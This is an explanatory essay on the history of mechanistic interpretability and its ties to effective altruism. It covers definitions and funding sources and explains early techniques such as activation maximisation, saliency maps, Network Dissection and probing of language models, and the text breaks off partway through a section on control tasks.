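# The origins of mechanistic interpretability and its relation to effective altruism

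## What the question means and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how the computations of a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Chris Olah, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the name in 2020 for work on networks that classify images. Most of the field has since turned to language models, and much of the work is now done at Anthropic, another AI company, and in groups that effective altruists fund. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, including reducing risks from AI. Accounts differ over whether the movement helped start the research or began funding it once it was already under way. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the field's name in several ways and often confuse effective altruism with neighbouring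 groups.

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the last layer gives good answers. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Someone with the weights can read every number and still have no idea how the network reaches its answers, because nobody chose those numbers by hand.

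Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that researchers at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition of the field in 2021, comparing it to reverse engineering a compiled program, which a machine runs, into source code that a person can read. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They illustrate why guessing is not enough with a small network that had learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and the researchers understood this only in retrospect.

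The literature often describes the parts of a network as features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit in terms of graphs. If the network is a graph G = (V, E), with neurons as the nodes V and weighted connections as the edges E, then a circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, that performs one coherent part of the network's computation.

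### Four senses of the term

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who study language models, found that their colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. In the narrow technical sense, the researcher has to show which internal steps cause the model to turn the input into the output. Their example is the induction head. An attention head is a component that a language model uses to look back over earlier text. Given the sequence ABABA, some heads search for an earlier A while others attend to whatever came after it, so the model predicts B. This sense excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and studies that only find a correlation between an activation and some property of the text. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it shows causes.

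The other two senses are cultural. In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic interpretability is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe use this sense to sort papers by their lead authors. Lead authors count as mechanistic if they entered the field through that community or through the alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They count as natural language processing (NLP) interpretability researchers if they have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic society for NLP. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research.

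Sorting research by community can place a method inside the field but leave out the paper it came from. Neel Nanda, who wrote a popular guide to the field, listed activation patching as mechanistic. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one of a model's internal activations with the one from another input to test whether the change affects the output. Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in a language model, but classed that paper, which uses the technique, as not mechanistic.

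In the narrow cultural sense, the field is linked to the AI safety community by definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe newcomers from outside language research, some from outside machine learning altogether, who were often drawn in by the argument that language models posed an existential risk. A tie to effective altruism in particular would still need separate evidence. The broad cultural sense makes independence just as easy to establish, because it includes decades of work on models that people can read directly, such as the decision trees of the 1980s.

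The technical definitions leave the question open, though a very narrow one can also prejudge it. Some researchers want to reserve the name for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, that would exclude most of the early work that carried the name, including the work on induction heads. It would also leave Olah out, which would be odd in a history of mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues define the field more loosely, as work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise to new cases, and their definition includes studies of image classifiers from before 2020. A similar definition would work for a history, covering research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, regardless of who did it and where they published.

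### Effective altruism and its neighbours

Effective altruists try to weigh everyone's interests equally and to direct money and careers to wherever evidence and argument suggest they will do the most good. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 as an umbrella for two groups, one focused on giving and the other on careers. Global health and farm animal welfare were large causes then and still are.

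AI became a cause in effective altruism through longtermism. Longtermists argue that if people not yet born matter as much as people alive now, if there may be very many of them, and if present choices can affect their lives, then even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction could be worth a great deal. This argument made advanced AI a priority for those who thought it might cause extinction. Concern about AI was older than the movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, began in 2000 under another name, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, which later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, connections between AI safety and the young movement strengthened in 2013, the year before Bostrom's book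 *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public.

Open Philanthropy has been the largest grantmaker in this network. According to GiveWell (2017), it started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes a fairly dramatic change of view about both the risks of advanced AI and the promise of the ideas and people around effective altruism, which suggests that the organisation's interest in the two developed together. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has guided over $4 billion of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving across all causes, and claims to have "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015 onward. That claim is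 a funder's estimate of its own importance and concerns AI safety as a whole, so it is weak evidence about interpretability.

Smaller sums come from pooled funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund. Saphra and Wiegreffe also count the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, among the effective altruist charities that have together given millions for mechanistic interpretability. Under a stricter definition, it might count as a general AI safety organization rather than an effective altruist one.

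AI safety and effective altruism are easy to conflate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple account on which any project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. On that account, an engineer who studies why a medical classifier fails is doing safety research, even if they have never heard of effective altruism. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that people in the field often talk as if AI safety were something narrower. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a narrower community, for which ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk were "foundational". The two works are compatible because the first concerns what counts as safety research and the second concerns a particular group of people.

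LessWrong is a web forum for discussing rationality and AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The forum's readership overlaps with effective altruism, but many members care about AI risk without sharing the movement's views on charity. A post there shows which audience the writer wanted to reach. A salary from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic is company money, regardless of what the employee or the company's investors believe.

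### Four kinds of dependence

A research programme can depend on a movement for its ideas, money, people or motives, and can depend on it for just one of these.

If one group borrowed ideas from another, citations and the order in which methods appeared should show it. Dates alone rule out some borrowing, since the early single-neuron studies listed in Sharkey and colleagues' review start in 2009, three years before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed. Citations are a poor guide to later years because, Saphra and Wiegreffe report, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and for 2024 found 23 items matching both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine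 learning". These counts are a rough measure because the database does not list forum posts, many people who do related work never use the name, and biologists and engineers use similar words for other things. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk building their own intellectual community outside the universities. When groups are this separate, a missing citation may mean only that the later authors had not read the earlier ones.

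Funding can be traced through acknowledgements and funders' published lists of grants, but these also need careful reading. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put together Sharkey and colleagues' review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and non-profits, and the review includes a warning that its views are not necessarily those of any one of them. It would be a mistake to read the sponsor's opinions into it. Lists of grants also leave out company salaries, so counting grants overstates philanthropy's share of total funding.

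A grant record shows who paid whom, how much and sometimes when, but not who chose the direction of the research. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* describes $110,000 from the Longtermism Fund to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, two Harvard professors, to develop "their" interpretability work. The word "their" is accurate because both had already worked on interpretability. The same page mentions an influential earlier project to which Wattenberg was a key contributor, and both professors had co-written *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, on a language model's internals, in 2021. The grant may have let them do more work or do it sooner, but they might also have found the money elsewhere, and the record doesn't show which.

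Funders can still steer a field without steering any one grantee. Coefficient Giving first chooses causes, based on how much they matter, how little money they already attract and how much additional funding would help, and then looks for grants within them. That choice can change how many people enter a subject and what they call it. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the prospect of grants and students helped persuade established language researchers to adopt the word "mechanistic". Evidence that a funder set the direction of the research itself would include a call for proposals that named the problem before anyone was working on it, a researcher who changed subject after receiving a grant, or testimony from the people involved.

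For people, the evidence comes from careers and interviews, which can show where researchers trained, who recruited them, and whom they knew when they chose their subject. Since 2021 one important route into the field has been ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme supported by an existential-risk charity in Berkeley. Researchers' descriptions of themselves are less reliable, because people change the labels they use. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, so a researcher's answer today is weak evidence of what the same person would have said in 2018.

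Motives are the hardest to establish. A stated reason is most reliable when it was given at the time of the decision by someone with nothing to gain from it. Applicants to a safety funder have reason to mention safety, and authors writing for a computer vision conference have reason to leave it out. Second-hand reports add to the difficulty. Saphra and Wiegreffe list social responsibility, curiosity and the wish for better tools as motives common to the mechanistic and NLP communities, and they attribute fear of catastrophe to many mechanistic researchers but not to NLP researchers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka nevertheless cite them for the claim that AI safety was the two communities' common goal.

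### Three rival accounts

According to one account, the field began independently of effective altruism. Researchers working on image networks wanted to know what the networks had learned, found existing methods disappointing, and began to study neurons and weights directly. Effective altruists later brought grants and recruits. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history comes close to this account in tracing the movement to distinct technical aims in computer vision.

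A rival account holds that personal ties and concern about AI safety shaped the field from the start. Few people began the programme, and if they already feared advanced AI or moved among people who did, then the social circle around effective altruism influenced the work before any grant did. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *In continued defense of effective altruism*, listing the foundations of AI interpretability among the movement's achievements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats Olah as central in his short history of the field, as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme, but makes no such claim for the movement. If the field owes a lot to one person, that person's friends and motives matter more in explaining its origins. Amodei adds that his own experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view.

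Mechanistic interpretability may also have no single origin. Vision researchers, language researchers and Olah's collaborators could have developed overlapping methods separately, and one name could have spread to all of them later. This account fits the existence of two communities with similar techniques and little contact. But because every field has several sources, the account could be true of any field, so its defenders need to show that the methods converged and not just that the name became popular.

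| | Independent birth, later patronage | Ties from the start | Several lineages that merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Early papers build on vision research and neuroscience | Early papers take their problems from writing on AI risk | Similar methods appear in separate groups that seldom cite one another |
| Money | Universities and companies pay first; grants follow once methods exist | Effective altruist donors make the first work possible | Separate sources pay for each line, then some funders support several |
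| People | Founders meet the movement after choosing their subject | Founders know its circles before they choose | Founders have different training and later share projects |
| Motives | Early texts speak of curiosity or better engineering | Early texts or private plans speak of safety | Reasons differ from group to group |

Different rows can support different columns. The ideas could have come from vision research, while the motivation to pursue them for a decade came from fear of what AI might do. Not every early tie to effective altruism supports the second column, either. The field could have begun independently of the movement even if a founder had effective altruist friends in 2014, but not if the founder took up or dropped a research plan because of them.

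## Looking inside image classifiers, 2009–2018

Researchers in computer vision were studying the insides of neural networks by 2009, before effective altruists took an interest in AI. Over the next decade they developed methods for describing the units inside a network, as circuit research later did, and methods for marking the pixels in an image that most affect the network's output. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the pixel-marking methods dominated interpretability in computer vision when Olah introduced the word "mechanistic".

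### Drawing what a unit responds to

Units in the first layer of an image network are easy to inspect. Each has one weight per pixel, so a researcher can print the weights as a picture, which often looks like an edge or a pen stroke. Units in later layers take their input from other units, and their weights don't correspond to pixels. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for a picture instead. Let h(x) be the activation of one unit when the network receives the image x, with the trained weights held fixed. They looked for

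x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values and ρ is a constant. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation just by scaling up the image. For a first-layer unit, h(x) = w·x + b, and the best image is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is the picture of the weights again. The method therefore extends the older one to deeper layers.

No formula gives the best image for a deeper unit, so Erhan and colleagues searched for it step by step, a technique they called activation maximisation. They started from random pixels and computed the gradient of h, which measures how quickly the activation changes as each pixel changes. They moved the pixels a little in the direction of the gradient, rescaled the image to size ρ and repeated this until the activation stopped rising much. Training a network uses similar arithmetic but changes the weights instead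 of the images.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks that had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and from small patches of photographs. For a given unit, nine random starting images usually led to roughly the same picture. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many peaks. Some of the pictures for digits looked like malformed digits, and some of those for photographs showed corners. When they fed each unit's picture to all the units, it mostly activated the unit it came from. When they enlarged the patches from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single picture, and they suspected it had worked before only because the data were simple.

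Interest in the question grew after 2012, when a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations in these maps back to the pixels that caused them. They ran a photograph through the network, kept one activation in a chosen layer, set the rest of that layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse. Max pooling, a step in the network, keeps the largest value in each small region and discards its position, so they recorded the positions during the forward run and used them in the reverse one.

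They did this for the nine strongest activations of each filter. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges between colours, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. One fifth-layer filter responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the reconstructions showed that it was detecting the grass in the background.

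The pictures also revealed two flaws in the winning network from 2012: its first layer was missing patterns of medium fineness, and its second contained artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. To fix these, Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them across the image two pixels at a time instead of four. Their network's top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among its five best guesses, was 1.7 percentage points lower than the 2012 network's.

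They also slid a grey square over photographs and recorded how the network's answer changed. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the top answer became "tennis ball". This is a causal test, but it changes the image rather than part of the network. It shows that the face mattered to the answer, but not which internal steps made it matter.

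Activation maximisation still gave poor images for large networks. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several constraints on the search that together made the images easier to recognise. Olah and others at Google used the same technique in DeepDream and their later work on feature visualisation.

### From gradients to saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to whole classes, producing images that a network scored highly as a given kind of object. They also used gradients to explain the network's answer for one particular photograph. If the score for a class were linear, S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

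S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, in which w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

Take an image with three pixels and the score

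S = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₃ − 0.5)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the image (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), the first term is 1.2 and the second is 0, so S = 1.2. The gradient is (2, −1, 0), and the saliency map is (2, 1, 0). Raising the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, as the gradient predicts. The map gives the second pixel half as much importance as the first, but the absolute value hides the fact that it counts against the class. It gives the third pixel no importance at all, yet raising that pixel to 0.9 would double the score. A gradient describes only small changes.

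Simonyan and colleagues checked that the maps contained real information by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without information about where the objects were. They also showed that the reverse pass used by Zeiler and Fergus was almost the same calculation as a gradient. The two differ at each ReLU, where an ordinary gradient passes a signal back only if the unit was active in the forward pass, while Zeiler and Fergus's method passes it back only if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the Zeiler and Fergus method did not produce sharp pictures for the higher layers of a network without max pooling. The paper introduced a replacement, guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back only if both conditions are met.

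Gradients also fail when a network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would give the input no credit for the output, even though it is the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

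IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x′ = 0 and x = 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. The attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline x′. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points.

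Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to choose this method because they could find no experiment that distinguished a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. One axiom requires that if changing a single input changes the output, that input must receive some credit. Another requires that two networks that always give the same outputs receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. The mathematics came from economists' work on dividing the cost of a project among its users. The axioms do not settle every case. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a rival method from the same economic literature splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

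The requirement that equivalent networks get equal attributions makes sense for explaining a prediction, but mechanistic researchers want to know how the network computes it. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

### The sanity checks

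By 2018 researchers had many methods for drawing saliency maps and often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. If a map stays the same after someone erases what the network learned, it cannot explain what the network learned.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They started with the weights nearest the output and worked back towards the input in 17 stages, drawing new saliency maps as they went, until no learned weights remained. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

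In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues broke the connection between images and labels by shuffling the labels in two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of items of clothing. They trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

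Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM weights the feature maps in the last convolutional layer by how strongly they affect the class score. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and in the label test they still highlighted most of the digit. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by those from guided backpropagation, also failed.

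Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers kept the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class, the maps stopped resembling the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But if they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. The method multiplies an average gradient by the input, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero however the network behaves. A white digit on a black background will therefore still look like a digit in the map even if the weights are random.

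Guided backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues used a network of one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum to explain how gradients can produce edges. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. Across a uniform patch, the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge stands out in the map whatever the filter has learned.

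"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that methods which fail its tests are no use for debugging a model or explaining how it relates images to labels, and that looking at the maps is a poor way to judge the methods. The paper did not present the tests as a verdict on existing methods. Passing them does not show that a method is accurate, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong about what the network does.

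The failures are also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the weight test's results depend on the images used. In a photograph of a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector may highlight the same pixels. The paper instead used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but the warning against judging maps by eye still holds, because nobody knows what the correct map should look like.

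Olah later chose the word "mechanistic" to set circuit research apart from saliency. Gradients nevertheless came back as a tool for finding circuits, with internal activations in place of pixels. Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for each activation a researcher wants to test, which is slow when there are millions of them. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. If a is the value of an activation on one input, a′ is its value on another and L is some measure of the output, then

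L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a

This applies the Taylor expansion behind saliency maps inside the network. Like saliency maps, it is less reliable where the response has levelled off, and some circuit researchers use integrated gradients to correct for that. They can then run the slower test on the activations that look most important. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic researchers also present attention patterns as maps of the input, though they more often check these maps with causal tests.

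### Network Dissection

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went back to individual units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the work of deciding what each unit responds to. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, examples of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and textures. They ran every image through a network and, for each unit, marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its values. Then they compared the marked area M with the area L that people had labelled with a given concept:

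IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either, with each count totaled over the whole collection before dividing. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 200 and the two share 60, the score is 60/240 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, and gave it the label with the highest score.

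That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because each unit marks only a small part of the images. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can score at most 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if it never responds to anything else. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The group also asked people whether the automatic labels fit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, raters had found 194 of 256 units interpretable. They accepted the automatic labels for 71% of these, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few words for simple patterns.

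A network's task affected which detectors it developed. Networks that classified scenes had more object detectors than networks that classified objects, probably because recognising a kitchen involves recognising the things in it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs had no colour.

The group's main experiment tested an earlier paper's claim that random combinations of units were as interpretable as the units themselves. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to wheels, with activations a and b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can give the same answers, but the first new unit responds to both dogs and wheels.

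Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If random directions were as meaningful as the original units, the count should have stayed about the same. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual units, though nothing required this. The result gave later researchers a reason to start by studying individual neurons.

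Network Dissection did not show that neurons were always the right parts to study. The method gives each unit one label, even if it responds to several things. One unit in another network responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, and Olah's group later made such units a central problem. A high score also shows only that a unit is active where an object appears, and the unit might not affect the network's answer. A follow-up by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), used the labelled units to explain individual predictions, which came closer to linking the units with the network's behaviour.

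### Who paid for the work, and why they did it

The acknowledgements and affiliations in these papers show where most of the money came from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged the explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in their follow-up to Network Dissection, but the original paper's acknowledgements don't include it.

| Work | Public money | Companies and other sources |
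|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, 2009 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | US National Science Foundation | Microsoft Research; a Sloan Fellowship |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | European Research Council | Nvidia (donated hardware) |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017 | None named | Google (employer) |
| Bau and colleagues, 2017, and follow-up | US National Science Foundation; US Office of Naval Research; DARPA's explainable AI programme (follow-up only) | Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook and Nvidia; an MIT data initiative |
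| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | None named | Google (employer of most authors) |

This table lists the US military twice but no effective altruist funders. That is unsurprising for the earliest papers, because the movement was too young to have much money for AI research. The absence is more informative for 2017 and 2018, when Open Philanthropy was already making grants related to AI risk. The table covers only a few well-known papers, so it doesn't rule out effective altruist grants to other researchers. But it shows that researchers could develop the main methods with ordinary academic and company money.

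The researchers also gave ordinary reasons for their work. Erhan and colleagues wanted to understand how and why deep networks work, and compared their approach to neuroscientists' studies of single neurons. Zeiler and Fergus called the lack of understanding "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, and said that without that understanding, building better networks came down to trial and error. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to debug networks and to help doctors judge a network's reading of a retinal scan. Adebayo and colleagues mentioned regulation and hidden bias. None of them presented the work as a way to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

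Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, the Harvard professors whom the movement later supported through the Longtermism Fund, co-wrote the 2017 paper on SmoothGrad, a method that reduces noise in saliency maps by averaging the maps for slightly altered copies of an image. Adebayo and colleagues included SmoothGrad in their tests and thanked Wattenberg for his comments.

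## Probing and causal tests of language models, 2015–2021

Researchers in computational linguistics could not borrow much from the study of image classifiers, because their networks turned words and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) that nobody could view as pictures. From about 2015 they trained small classifiers, called probes, to find out what information the vectors contained. By 2020 several groups were also changing the vectors inside language models to test which information the models used. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic interpretability researchers now use all the main methods of this earlier work.

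### Reading information from a layer

As Hewitt and Liang (2019) recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the first probes were linear classifiers that read properties such as tense and gender from the vectors of single words. In 2016 three groups independently began probing the middle layers of deep networks. Two of them worked on language. The third, Alain and Bengio (2016), worked on images and gave the method its usual form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If h is the list of activations in one layer, their probe computes

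f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights, W and b, and leaves the network as it was. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once.

With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = w·h + b. In an example with invented numbers, a small language model has three neurons in its middle layer. Their activations are (2, 3, 1) after the model reads "The dogs near the gate" and (0, 1, 0) after it reads "The dog near the gate". Suppose a probe for plural subjects has learned the weights w = (0, 2, 0) and b = −4. For the first sentence, z = 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the subject is plural. For the second, z = −2 and the probability is 0.12, so the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

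Alain and Bengio trained a probe on each of many layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 51% about three-quarters of the way through the network and 31% near the end. Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones. If X is the image, Y one layer and Z a later layer computed from Y, then

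I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. What improves is how easily a simple classifier can get at the information. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a page of computer code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn anyone in time.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) applied probes to whole sentences in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They made sentence vectors either by averaging the vectors of the words or by using an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, trained to compress a sentence into a vector and then reproduce it. Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer, trained to use a sentence's vector to predict the sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, or which of two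 words came first.

When the LSTM's vectors had enough dimensions, the researchers could predict a sentence's length band from them 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. With the averages, they were right 45% to 65% of the time, which surprised them because averaging seems to discard length. They found that the average vector gets shorter as a sentence gets longer, because positive and negative numbers cancel out.

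From the averages, a probe could also identify which of two words came first in 70% of cases, even though word order doesn't affect an average. Adi and colleagues therefore gave the probe only the two words, without the sentence vector, and its accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The probe had mostly learned that some English words tend to come before others. With the LSTM's sentence vectors, the probe had reached 91%, and removing them caused a large drop, so those vectors did contain information about word order.

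### Finding a parse tree in a vector space

Those tests covered only surface properties. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looked for grammar. A parse tree shows a sentence's grammar by connecting each word to the words that depend on it. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word "store" is next to "was", but it is the chef who is out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away.

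Hewitt and Manning asked whether distances between word vectors matched distances in the tree. A model's vectors hold many other kinds of information too, so they first applied a matrix B that could pick out the relevant part. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

They trained B on sentences that linguists had already parsed, to minimize the average gap between this number and the number of steps in the tree. If B put "was" at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "store" at (1, √3), the squared distances would be 1 from "was" to "chef", 3 from "chef" to "store" and 4 from "was" to "store", exactly as in the tree.

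To score the probe on new sentences, Hewitt and Manning joined the words with the shortest set of connections and counted how many matched the true parse tree. They tested ELMo and BERT, two language models released in 2018. The best layer of BERT's larger version got 82.5% of the connections right, and ELMo's first layer got 77.0%. Joining each word to the next one scored 48.9%. A version of ELMo whose layer for combining words had random weights scored 59.8%, so most of the improvement over joining adjacent words came from training. Neither model had been trained on parse trees. Accuracy did not improve when B used more than 64 or 128 dimensions, although the models' vectors had 768 or 1,024.

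The structural probe tests a more specific claim than most probes because it defines the geometric form the information should take. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a more complex probe would almost certainly recover more of the tree. In a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt also conceded that a probe cannot show whether a model has learned something, only whether the model encodes it in a form the probe can extract.

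### Control tasks

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself, as Adi and colleagues' probe did with word order. Hewitt and Liang measured this risk by giving probes a task that the language model could not have learned. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, such as "plural noun", and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

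They tried several probes on ELMo's first layer.

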